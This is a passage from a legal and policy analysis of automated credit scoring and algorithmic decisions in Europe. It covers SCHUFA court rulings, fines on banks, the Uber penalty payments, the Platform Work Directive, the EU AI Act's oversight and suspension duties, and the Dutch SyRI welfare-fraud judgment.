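Austria's credit agencies also won an important point in a separate dispute over their data. In September 2026, heise online's *Bonitätsscoring ohne Anhaltspunkte* (2026) reported that the country's Supreme Court had allowed credit scoring without real information about a person's payment behaviour and had objected only to the trade in addresses. noyb's *Oberster Gerichtshof*, apparently about the same judgment, emphasised the objection that another agency, CRIF, had broken the GDPR's purpose limitation rule by collecting data from address publishers. CRIF may have to get its data elsewhere, but the court did not prohibit scoring.

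## SCHUFA, two German banks and Uber: orders, fines and penalty payments

Austria's data protection authority banned one firm from scoring one man, for reasons unrelated to the poor explanation he received. In Germany and the Netherlands, courts and authorities have mostly ordered firms to provide explanations, fined them or made them pay damages, while leaving the systems running. The one German order that comes close to a suspension also protects only one person.

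### An order to explain a score of 85.96%

The dispute behind the CJEU's 2023 ruling on credit scores began in July 2018, when a woman applied to the lender TeamBank for a €5,000 loan. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, meaning roughly one in seven people with her profile would fail to pay. TeamBank classed this as a "significantly increased to high risk" and refused her. According to PPC Land, SCHUFA had no record of her ever missing a payment.

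SCHUFA had calculated the score with a formula built for TeamBank's EasyCredit loans, which attract riskier borrowers than ordinary bank loans. That explains why the formula was strict with everyone, but not why she got a low score. SCHUFA's general answer to her questions didn't explain that either. She complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who decided in June 2020 that SCHUFA had told her enough.

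The Administrative Court of Wiesbaden disagreed. PPC Land dates its judgment to 19 November 2025. IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), which summarises the court's press release of 19 December, gives the date of the press release for the judgment as well. Under the judgment, as PPC Land describes it, SCHUFA must tell the woman:

- which of her data it used, and why such data help to predict whether someone will pay
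- which items influenced the score most, in order
- how a change to individual items would have changed the score
- whether her neighbourhood played a part
- why 85.96% counted as a significantly increased to high risk

SCHUFA may keep the formula secret, including the exact weights and how the model combines factors. It doesn't have to reveal which people it compared her with or how they had paid their debts.

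These two parts are in some tension, because SCHUFA could state the effect of each item correctly but keep the interactions between them secret, leaving her with a wrong idea of what would happen if she improved two items at once.

The court did not order SCHUFA to do anything, because the woman had sued the regulator. It held that the regulator must act against SCHUFA but may choose how. Ordering SCHUFA to answer her request properly would be enough. Nothing in the accounts of the judgment suggests that the regulator must limit SCHUFA's scoring in the meantime.

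The court allowed an appeal, including one directly to Germany's Federal Administrative Court. According to an unsigned, partisan post on the federal data protection commissioner's forum, the case is pending before the higher administrative court in Kassel, but this is weak evidence. It is unclear whether the woman has received her explanation, more than eight years after the refusal.

### SCHUFA's new score

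SCHUFA had meanwhile decided to replace the kind of score it was defending. The old system was hard to explain partly because of its size. Blasek (2025) counts six scores for different industries, drawn from more than 250 criteria. In April 2025, two months after the CJEU's ruling on explanations, SCHUFA announced a score with twelve criteria. Each criterion is worth a published number of points, so people can add up their own scores.

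This solves much of the problem by design, since the points are the contributions and nobody has to estimate them. The announcement also hurt SCHUFA in court, because the Wiesbaden judges saw no plausible reason for secrecy about the old score when the company was prepared to publish the new one.

The new score was in use by June 2026, but complaints continued. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), covers complaints about how transparent and comprehensible the new scoring is. A person can check the sum from the published points, but can't learn from them why a criterion is worth 40 points instead of 20, or whether the lender combined the score with its own information.

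The new score also does not help the woman from 2018, because her answer still depends on the TeamBank formula and her data as they stood in July 2018.

### Who has to prove that the score mattered

A person can demand an explanation from a credit agency only if its score played a decisive part in someone's decision about her. That is hard to prove because she rarely knows how the bank decided. On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice made this easier to prove.

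Four people had sued SCHUFA to make it explain how it had calculated their scores. According to Hesse (2026) in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, the court held that a claimant generally only has to show that a company received her score and made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive.

The presumption would not help the Austrian man whose score a mail-order company had looked up, because he could not point to a refusal. Someone whose bank turned her down two days after receiving her score could rely on the presumption, but in Austria she might have to show how much the score had influenced the bank's decision.

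The court set aside the earlier judgments in part, according to Schebitz's *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (2026), and ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the four claimants' cases will be heard again in Dresden. Until then, SCHUFA owes the claimants nothing further. It had already sent them tables with their scores, the estimated probability that they would pay, and the types of data used, with the default risk attached to each. The court found that this would not be enough if the claimants turn out to have a right to an explanation, but left the judges in Dresden to decide exactly what the explanation must contain.

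### Damages in Bayreuth, an injunction in Bamberg

A regional court had already worked out what such an explanation could look like. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, a judgment of 29 April 2025, concerns a claimant who had repeatedly applied for small consumer loans, typically of €2,500 or €3,000, and been refused every time. The published text does not name the defendant, but PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* identifies it as SCHUFA.

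The court listed 19 occasions when SCHUFA had sent out her scores. For each, SCHUFA had to state the score, the data behind it and, for every item of data, what the score would have been without that item. The judges thought this information would help her more than a formula, because she could see what to avoid in future. They also doubted that it would help a competitor, because in their view SCHUFA owed its position less to its software than to the many businesses that regularly report data to it.

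The method is clear, but like all such methods it has a weakness when factors interact. In the invented score from earlier, an applicant loses an extra 40 points for combining high card utilisation with two missed payments. Her score rises by 90 points if the lender replaces only her utilisation with the average, and by 70 if it replaces only her missed payments. Both figures include the same 40 points, so an applicant who adds them together would expect to gain 160 points but would gain only 120 if both were replaced.

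Conversely, two unpaid bills may each appear harmless because the other is enough to lower the score. The court anticipated this and ordered SCHUFA to group similar items that make no difference individually and to state their joint effect. The order doesn't cover items of different kinds, such as a missed payment and an exhausted credit card, so if either alone was enough to lower the score, SCHUFA could truthfully report that neither made a difference.

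The court also awarded the claimant €3,000, or about €158 for each occasion. This compensated her for feeling powerless because she didn't know which of her data counted against her or what she should do about it. It did not cover the loans she had missed, since the banks might have refused her even if SCHUFA had followed the rules. She had asked for at least €5,000, and because she lost on most of her other requests, she had to pay three-quarters of the costs of the case.

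The most relevant requests she lost were for a declaration that SCHUFA's automated scoring of her was unlawful and an order to stop scoring her by purely automated means. The court found that no exception to Article 22 applied, that SCHUFA had no procedure for a person to intervene in the calculation, and that its explanations were inadequate. It still rejected these requests as inadmissible, because the lawfulness of a score depends on who receives it and what that company does with it. A general order would have left those questions to whichever court had to enforce it.

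The regional court in Bamberg had gone further a month earlier, on 26 March 2025. According to PayTechLaw, it prohibited SCHUFA from producing and passing on the claimant's score solely by automated means, and awarded the claimant €1,000. The court reasoned, according to the headnotes of LG Bamberg's *Immaterieller Schadensersatzanspruch infolge der Mitteilung eines automatisiert berechneten Bonitätsscores* (2025), that Article 22 protects individuals, so a person can use ordinary civil law to stop a breach of it. Like the Austrian ban, the order protected one person and rested on the prohibition of automated decisions, which a better explanation would not have lifted.

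It is uncertain whether either judgment still stands. No appeal ruling on the Bayreuth case appears to be public, but the higher court for the region has been unsympathetic to similar claims. OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) is a preliminary ruling of 21 January in a case from Würzburg, where the claimant wanted much the same as the one in Bayreuth. The court said it intended to dismiss the appeal. It saw no right to scores calculated with human involvement, and it refused to make the agency prove anything about its customers' decisions. It cited similar rulings by the higher courts in Munich and Hamm.

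The Federal Court of Justice has since undercut the second point. The Würzburg claimant would probably have lost anyway, having only a vague suspicion that a score had lost them a flat. The Bayreuth claimant, however, could match scores to refusals one by one, so her right to an explanation looks fairly secure under the October ruling. That ruling, as reported, concerned explanations and legal costs, so it doesn't support a claimant who wants the scoring itself to stop.

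### Two fines for unexplained card refusals

Regulators have dealt more quickly with firms that refuse customers themselves, because it is clear who made the decision. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Fine Against Bank for Lack of Transparency About Automated Decision* records that Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 on 31 May 2023.

A customer applied for a credit card through an online form that asked about income, occupation and personal details. The bank's algorithm combined his answers with outside data and refused the application without giving a specific reason. He had a good credit score and a high regular income, so the refusal made no sense to him. Moldova's data protection authority (NCPDP) summarised the case in *German Federal Data Protection Authority imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank*. By its account, the bank should have named the main reasons for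 the refusal, including the data and factors behind it and the criteria for rejecting an applicant. Most of these items would be familiar to a US lender.

The Berlin commissioner found breaches of the right of access in Article 15, of Article 22(3) and of the transparency principle in Article 5. The Article 22(3) finding fits the view that an explanation is one of the safeguards for automated decisions, which is the first step in the argument that an unexplained decision is unlawful. The commissioner did not draw that conclusion. She fined the bank for its conduct and did not announce a ban on its automated refusals. In her press release, she counted it in the bank's favour that it had admitted the breaches, already changed its processes and promised further improvements.

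The Hamburg case looks very similar. The city's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company in his *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), published on 30 September. He did not name the company or describe it as a bank. The company's software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit, and the company had not properly answered when they asked why.

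The Hamburg company also made considerable efforts to improve how it handled such requests, so the commissioner substantially reduced the fine, which the company accepted. The commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, said that a body whose software decides about people must be able to explain the main reasons comprehensibly. His statement mentions no order to halt or change the software. The improvements concerned the process for answering customers, so the same model may well have gone on refusing applications.

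### Uber and the price of an incomplete answer

A penalty payment grows until the company complies, so it should work better than a fine when a company would rather pay than explain its decisions. Uber's case in the Netherlands, where it has its European headquarters, was a test of this.

Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its systems flagged them for fraud, and had told them little about what they had supposedly done. Uber argued that Article 22 did not apply because its employees had reviewed the cases. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the employees' role had been little more than symbolic and treated most of the closures as automated decisions. It ordered Uber to explain which factors had led to those decisions and how much each had counted, and rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding this information.

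Uber's answers did not satisfy the drivers, who went back to court. According to Worker Info Exchange, which supported them, the Amsterdam District Court decided in October 2023 that the explanations for two drivers were still incomplete and that Uber owed €584,000 in penalty payments, or 146 days at €4,000 a day.

These rulings penalised Uber for not explaining past account closures but did not suspend its fraud detection software. If the software had flagged another driver during those 146 days, Uber could have closed that account too without increasing the daily penalty.

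### What platforms must do under the new directive

The Platform Work Directive (EU) 2024/2831 would change the outcome for drivers like these. It covers people who work through digital platforms, including the self-employed. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and workers in a country that missed the deadline may have to wait for the new rights.

Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. Under Article 11, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can also discuss the reasons with a contact person and ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. These rights also cover decisions that software only supports, so a platform cannot avoid them by having an employee approve the result.

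Suppose a platform's software flags 200 drivers for fraud in one week, 15 of them without a usable reason. An employee has to decide all 200 cases and write down the reasons. For the 15, the employee can check the trip records for evidence and leave the account open if there is none, but can't give "the system flagged you" as the reason. A platform that obeys both articles therefore has to defer those 15 closures, although the directive does not declare an unexplained closure void.

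The directive also requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or that decisions infringed workers' rights, the platform must take the necessary steps under Article 10, including, "if appropriate", modifying the system or discontinuing its use. Article 11 imposes a similar duty when a review finds that a decision infringed someone's rights.

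A worker could argue that closing an account without giving reasons infringes the right to receive them, and so triggers the directive's duty to modify or discontinue the system. The platform could reply that the decision was correct and only the letter was defective. On the worker's reading, the directive comes closer to a true trigger than anything in the GDPR, because the platform must act without waiting for a regulator. Even then, the platform could modify its fraud software by adding a reliable record of reasons, and would then have little cause to discontinue it.

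### Would it have been cheaper to stop?

None of the firms has published what a halt would have cost, so only rough comparisons are possible. SCHUFA (2026) reported group revenue of €304.0 million for 2025, or about €830,000 a day. The €3,000 from Bayreuth equals about five minutes of revenue. SCHUFA also earns money from other services, so a halt to scoring would cost less than its full revenue, but still far more than €3,000.

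Excluding a one-off gain, the SCHUFA group's operating profit for 2025 was €61.0 million. Awards of €3,000 each to about 20,000 people a year would use up that profit. SCHUFA holds data on 68 million people, so the October ruling on proof could matter more to the company than any single judgment so far.

For the two card companies, human review is the better comparison, because they could have kept accepting customers automatically. If an employee costs €40 an hour and needs half an hour to reconsider a refusal, each review costs €20.

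| Sanction | Amount | What it would have paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin fine | €300,000 | 15,000 reviews |
| Hamburg fine | €492,000 | 24,600 reviews |

If the Hamburg company refuses fewer than 24,600 applicants a year, reviewing every refusal for a year would have cost it less than the fine. But it pays the fine once and would pay for reviews every year, so a company that expects to be caught rarely would still save money by leaving the decisions to software. Writing better letters costs less than either the reviews or the fine.

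Uber's revenue in 2023 was about $37 billion, so the €584,000 penalty equaled less than nine minutes of revenue. But the penalty was high relative to the two explanations required, since €4,000 a day could have paid several people to work on them full-time.

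## The EU AI Act: human oversight, suspension of use and explanations

Under the GDPR, an organisation normally stops using a system because a regulator or court orders it to. Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act requires an organisation using a high-risk system to suspend it without waiting for an order if there is reason to think the system presents a certain kind of risk. The Act deals with explanations in other articles, and it does not settle whether losing an explanation is enough to trigger the duty to suspend.

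Most duties under the AI Act fall on providers, which develop a system and put it on the market, or on deployers, which use it. A bank that buys its credit-scoring software is a deployer, and one that builds its own is usually both.

The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include AI in regulated products (Annex I) and the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring and sorting job applications as examples of these uses. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) make clear that human involvement doesn't affect the classification. A bank whose employees really make the final decisions can therefore fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR and still have duties under the AI Act.

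### When the duties begin

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. The Act's general application date stayed at 2 August 2026 (FPF, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). The Omnibus on AI is separate from the pending changes to the GDPR.

| Articles | Subject | Start |
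|---|---|---|
| 13, 14, 20 and 26, for Annex III uses | Transparency, oversight, correction, suspension | 2 December 2027 |
| The same, for Annex I products | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| 79 and 86 | Action by authorities; right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
| 99 | Fines | 2 August 2025 |

The duties to oversee and suspend do not apply yet, so there can be no enforcement cases before December 2027.

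Many systems will remain exempt for longer. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to Recital 39 of the Digital Omnibus, the date the first unit of a type and model went on the market applies to all the others. A bank could therefore buy a scoring system in 2029 and have none of these duties, provided the vendor had lawfully sold the same model, unchanged since, to someone else in 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

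The rule could also discourage repairs. If a vendor redesigns an old system's failing explanation tool in 2028, the bank and the vendor may have to ask whether the redesign is a significant change that brings the whole system under the Act.

### Output that people can interpret, set aside and halt

Article 13(1), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. An applicant needs more than this, because a loan officer may know that a score of 431 means a 9% risk of default without knowing why this applicant scored 431. If the bank owes applicants reasons, it is difficult to use an unexplained score appropriately for refusing loans, although the bank could argue that Article 13 only requires the officer to be able to understand what the score means.

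The provider's instructions for use must describe, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output. The words "where applicable" suggest that lawmakers expected some high-risk systems to have no such capability.

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what the provider must enable them to do, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate. Three of the points matter here:

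- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools available for this (point c)
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output (point d)
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure (point e)

Point (d) makes deferral possible and point (e) makes suspension possible, but neither specifies when the overseer should use these options. If a loan officer receives a score without reasons and refuses the applicant anyway, the provider has still complied with Article 14, because the officer could have disregarded the score.

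Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority may be the hardest of these to provide. The stop button is of little use to loan officers if they need a director's signature to depart from a score, or if they miss their targets whenever they depart from one. A bank that organised its work like this would probably breach Article 26(2) even if its explanation tool worked perfectly.

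A bank has arguably not really assigned oversight to an employee who cannot interpret what she oversees. But this argument supports deferral more than suspension, because the bank could remedy the breach by giving her the file and letting her decide the case afresh.

### Do overseers notice bad outputs?

Articles 14 and 26 rest on the assumption that a competent person who can interpret an output will notice when it is wrong. Experimental support for this assumption is limited.

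*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined how 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some participants received advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

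Seeing how a model works can even make its errors harder to catch. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some participants could see the model's inner workings, while others saw a black box that made the same predictions. Those who saw the workings were worse at detecting and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

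In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two did alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Adding an explanation to the AI's output made no significant difference.

These studies used explanations that worked, so they don't show what happens when staff who have relied on a list of reasons for years suddenly lose it. Still, they weaken the claim that a bank loses a dependable safeguard when its overseers lose their explanations. The applicant may lose more, because she knows whether she missed the payment that the system counted against her, and the overseer usually doesn't.

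### The duty to suspend

Article 26(5) is a trigger in the sense used so far, and its threshold is low. The deployer needs only "reason to consider" that using the system according to its instructions *may* result in the system presenting a risk. It must then inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, without undue delay. It must also suspend use of the system, even if no authority has confirmed the risk.

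The risk must be of the kind defined in Article 79(1). The definition comes from general product safety law but is limited to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* shows. Under that law, a product presents a risk if it could harm a protected interest to a degree beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. A credit scoring system that refuses creditworthy people because of their ethnic origin would exceed that degree, whereas some mistaken refusals are expected of any imperfect predictor.

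The instructions for use can make an explanation a condition of using the system, although the Act itself does not. Suppose the manual requires the bank to read the system's reasons before it refuses anyone. If the reasons disappear, the bank can no longer follow the manual, and Article 26(1) requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they do. Refusing people on scores alone would then be unlawful, whether or not it was risky. The provider decides whether to include such a requirement, and might well do so if it is worried about liability, or prefer to leave it out if it is worried about sales.

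### Is a lost explanation itself a risk?

If the system's manual doesn't address this, suspension depends on whether a system without explanations presents a risk to fundamental rights. The argument that it does starts with discrimination and the right to an effective remedy, both covered by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Suppose a model refuses older people more often than their finances justify. An applicant who receives the reasons may notice that something closely related to her age counted against her. Without them, she and the employee who signs the refusal see only the outcome. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, makes this point about opaque algorithms in general. According to the *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), published by Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium),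 people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

Recital 37 of the Digital Omnibus supports this view by listing a lack of transparency, alongside bias and poor accuracy, among the risks inherent in AI systems. The Act requires a minimum level of transparency, so a system that falls below it arguably poses more risk than lawmakers considered acceptable. The bank does not need to know of a victim, because the possibility of a risk is enough. On this reading, a bank that knows it can no longer explain its refusals would have to suspend the system.

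The reply is that a broken explanation tool changes only the chance of discovering a mistake, not the scores. A model that refused a certain group of people before the tool broke would still refuse them afterwards. It is hard to see how an acceptable model becomes dangerous overnight when it treats everyone as before.

The structure of the Act also supports the reply, because it separates systems that break the rules from systems that present a risk. Under Article 20, providers must correct any system that does not conform to the Act, and they have further duties if it also presents a risk. Article 82 covers systems that comply but still present a risk. If every breach of Article 13 counted as a risk, the distinction in Article 20 would lose much of its purpose. Lawmakers also gave people a right to an explanation in Article 86, but did not add there that deployers must stop using a system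 if they cannot provide one.

For an outage of a few days, the reply seems right to the extent that the scores really are unchanged. It is less persuasive when the tool fails because of an update to the model, since the scores may then have changed in ways that nobody can trace. It also becomes less persuasive the longer the outage lasts, because the economy and the applicants change, and odd reasons for scores are one way staff might notice that a model is out of date.

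Even then, a bank may have other evidence about discrimination. It can compare refusal rates for men and women, or for different age groups, without explaining any individual refusal. Good results would give it less reason to suspect a risk. However, such comparisons would not reveal that the system had attributed a stranger's debts to one applicant. A missing explanation is therefore better understood as a warning sign that can contribute to a reason to suspend, together with others, than as one that is always sufficient by itself.

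### The exception for banks

Article 26(5) treats a financial institution's "monitoring obligation" as fulfilled if the institution complies with the EU internal governance requirements that apply to it.

The wording suggests that this exception covers only a bank's duty to monitor, not the whole paragraph. The paragraph uses the verb "monitor" for watching how the system operates and imposes the duties to inform and to suspend in a separate sentence, so a bank that finds a risk must still suspend use of the system.

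The exception may still weaken the duty in practice, because a bank has to find a risk before it can act on it. The bank's own controls may focus on whether the model predicts defaults. If they never cover explanations, the bank may not learn enough to have "reason to consider" that there may be a risk.

### What the provider must correct

The threshold for action is lower for the provider than for the deployer. Under Article 20, the provider must take corrective action immediately if it has reason to consider that its system does not conform to the Act, whether or not the system presents a risk. If a scoring system no longer produces explanations and banks can no longer interpret its output, the system does not comply with Article 13. The provider must then bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the deployers.

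If an explanation is lost, the software company may thus have to act while the bank remains free to carry on. The company doesn't necessarily have to switch anything off, because repairing the tool also restores conformity. If the system presents a risk, the company must also investigate the causes with the deployer that reported it and inform the authorities.

### Does the right to an explanation already apply?

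Article 86 lets a person obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision about her and of the decision's main elements. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the decision must be based on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right also covers decisions made partly by people.

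The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. For most consumer loans, the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive already does. Article 86 could give this right to a mortgage applicant if an employee refused her after weighing her credit score with other evidence, since she may not have it under either law.

On the face of the consolidated text, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because it belongs to Chapter IX and the Digital Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. But the rule for older systems in Article 111(2) covers the whole Act except its outright bans. Every credit-scoring system in use today was on the market before the cutoff of 2 December 2027. Read literally, the Act will therefore apply to the operators of those systems, including the banks that deploy them, only if the design changes significantly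 on or after that date. Until then, a refused applicant probably cannot use Article 86 against a bank.

Article 111(2) refers to operators, which include deployers. An objector could argue that recital 39 introduces this grace period to give providers enough time, not as a reason to withhold explanations from people. That would be a sensible policy, but a recital cannot override an article. There is also doubt about whether any system can be "high-risk" in law before the classification rules in Chapter III begin to apply, though this seems less serious because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

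Even once the right to an explanation becomes usable, Article 86 will not by itself void an unexplained decision or require the deployer to suspend the system.

### The size of the fines

Under Article 99(4), a deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider whose system doesn't meet Article 13 or 14, or that doesn't take the corrective action Article 20 requires. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and the Digital Omnibus extended this lower limit to somewhat larger firms.

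Article 99(4) does not list Article 86, the right to an explanation, so member states must set the penalties for breaching it themselves. These may include warnings and non-monetary measures, and the penalty for refusing an explanation under the Act may therefore vary from country to country. The GDPR's maximum fine for ignoring a request for an explanation is higher than the AI Act's maximum fine for failing to suspend a dangerous system.

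The Commission's AI Office supervises certain systems that run on general-purpose models, mainly those whose developer also made the model. The Digital Omnibus adds periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover, which the AI Office can use to enforce its compliance decisions on these systems.

### A bank loses its explanation module

Suppose a software company first sells a credit-scoring system in February 2028, too late for the grace period. A bank uses it to decide 500 loan applications a day and refuses about 100 of them. One Monday in June, an update breaks the module that lists the reasons for each score, but the system keeps producing scores.

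| | Only the module has failed | Refusals of older applicants have also jumped |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Tells the provider, checks the instructions, sets aside scores it can't use properly | Informs the provider and the authority, and suspends the system |
| Provider | Restores conformity immediately and informs other customers | Also investigates the cause with the bank and informs the authority |
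| Market surveillance authority | Takes any complaints into account | Evaluates the system, can order corrections and, if these fail, restrict or prohibit it |

On Monday, the bank's overseers can leave the 400 approvals to the software and have colleagues decide the 100 likely refusals afresh. At half an hour each, this takes 50 hours, or a full day's work for between six and seven employees. If the manual requires staff to review the reasons before refusing anyone, the bank must have colleagues decide these cases afresh or not decide them at all. Otherwise, the Act probably allows the bank to keep using the scores for a few days, but the Consumer Credit Directive still requires the bank to give refused borrowers an explanation if they ask for human intervention.

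By Wednesday, staff have noticed that the system would now refuse 35% of applicants over 60, compared with 20% before the update. The increase may have an innocent cause, but nobody can find it without the module. The bank now has reason to consider that the system may discriminate, so Article 26(5) applies. The bank must suspend the use of "that system", and the article does not mention partial suspension. If approvals have to stop as well, employees must handle all 500 daily applications, which takes 250 hours a day, enough work for 31 people. A bank that expects this has a strong incentive not to examine its refusal rates closely, which is another reason why it matters who does the monitoring.

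The bank may have had to report the failure even before Wednesday. The Act defines a serious incident to include a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights. Read literally, this could cover a broken module that prevents the bank from answering a GDPR request for an explanation. According to the European Commission, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The bank could therefore have a duty to report the loss of explanations before it has a duty to stop using the system.

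The provider's quickest remedy is probably to reverse the update, which would restore both the module and the old scores. If that doesn't work, the provider may have to disable the system for every bank that installed the update. The fact that most of these banks have not complained is not a defence.

The market surveillance authority for a bank is normally its financial supervisor. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to it under Article 85, which is reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. According to the European Commission's *Article 79* summary, an authority that considers that the system presents a risk evaluates whether it complies with the Act, pays particular attention to vulnerable groups and requires corrective action if it finds a breach. Article 79 gives the operator at most 15 working days to make the correction. If the operator doesn't act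 adequately, the authority provisionally restricts or prohibits the system. Even a fast authority would need several weeks to impose a restriction, so during the first days only the bank's own duty to stop using the system applies.

### Guidelines and standards

The Commission could clarify when a missing explanation requires suspension. Under the Digital Omnibus, its guidelines on the high-risk rules must now also cover Article 26. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists separate guidelines, planned for 2026, on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the obligations of providers and deployers. The Commission does not appear to have issued either set by early December.

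Work on technical standards is also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, was out by then. The Act presumes that a system conforming to these standards meets the corresponding requirements.

The draft standard on human oversight in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has separate clauses on helping overseers interpret outputs, on testing for automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine), and on the functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output or bringing the system to a safe state. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. A final version could clarify for providers how much help with interpretation Article 14 requires. It would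 not specify when a bank must suspend use of a system, because Article 26(5) ties that duty to the risk in the bank's own use.

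## Courts that stopped public systems: Dutch welfare-fraud scoring and Houston teacher ratings

No court has yet tested the AI Act's duty to suspend a risky system, but courts have dealt with secret government systems under older rights. In the Netherlands, judges struck down the legal basis of a welfare-fraud system under the right to private life. In Texas, a judge let teachers challenge secret performance ratings under the constitutional right to due process, and their school district then agreed to stop dismissing teachers over such ratings. Both rights bind public bodies, so a refused loan applicant could not normally use them against a private bank.

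### What SyRI linked and flagged

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a Dutch government system for finding possible fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes, as well as breaches of labour law. Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and other public bodies could ask the Minister of Social Affairs to combine their records. According to The Hague District Court's judgment *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (5 February 2020), the law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, debts, housing, pensions and health insurance. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that SyRI could not use.

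A foundation that handles data for municipalities first replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, then ran the combined records through a risk model. The model gave points for each risk indicator, more for rarer ones, and flagged people whose total reached a fixed threshold. The government's examples included someone who receives social assistance as a single person but a healthcare allowance for married couples.

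The foundation then restored the names of the people flagged, and analysts at the ministry's inspectorate decided who deserved investigation. The minister issued a risk report on each person they selected and could keep it for up to two years. A report could not be the sole basis for a penalty, but people might never learn that one existed about them, because the law did not require anyone to tell them unless they asked.

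The government refused to disclose the model, the indicators or the data used in particular projects, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour if they knew what SyRI looked for. It told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, not a self-learning system. The court could not check this because the government had given it no objectively verifiable information about the model. If the government's description was true, SyRI would have been fairly easy to explain, and the government had chosen not to explain it.

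### How secrecy made SyRI disproportionate

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A government that interferes with it has to pass several tests.

| Step | Question | The court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Does SyRI intrude on private life? | Yes, as both sides agreed |
| Legal basis | Is the law accessible and precise enough? | Left open |
| Aim | Does the intrusion serve a legitimate purpose? | Yes, the country's economic wellbeing |
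| Need | Is there a pressing social need? | Yes |
| Proportionality | Does the law strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life? | No |

The government's arguments largely succeeded until the court considered proportionality. The government put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the claimants did not dispute these figures. The court also agreed that the government should use new technology against fraud.

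But a fair balance required enough safeguards against abuse and arbitrary treatment. Someone named in a risk report could hardly defend herself without knowing how the model had reached its result. People the model did not flag could not check whether the government had the right to process their data.

The court was also concerned about discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in what it considered problem neighbourhoods, and the model could have picked up links to low income or an immigrant background. The court found that it could not assess whether the law controlled this risk sufficiently, because it could not see the indicators or the model. The analysts' review did not help, because their method was also secret. The court did not find that the model had actually picked up such links.

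This reasoning depends on who has to justify what. Article 8 required the government to justify its interference, so the court's inability to examine SyRI counted against the government, whereas under the AI Act ignorance of a risk can work in a bank's favour.

The government might still have been able to keep the model secret from the public. The court objected to the lack of insight into the model, "or at least" to the lack of further legal safeguards to make up for that. An independent body that examined the model before each project might have been such a safeguard.

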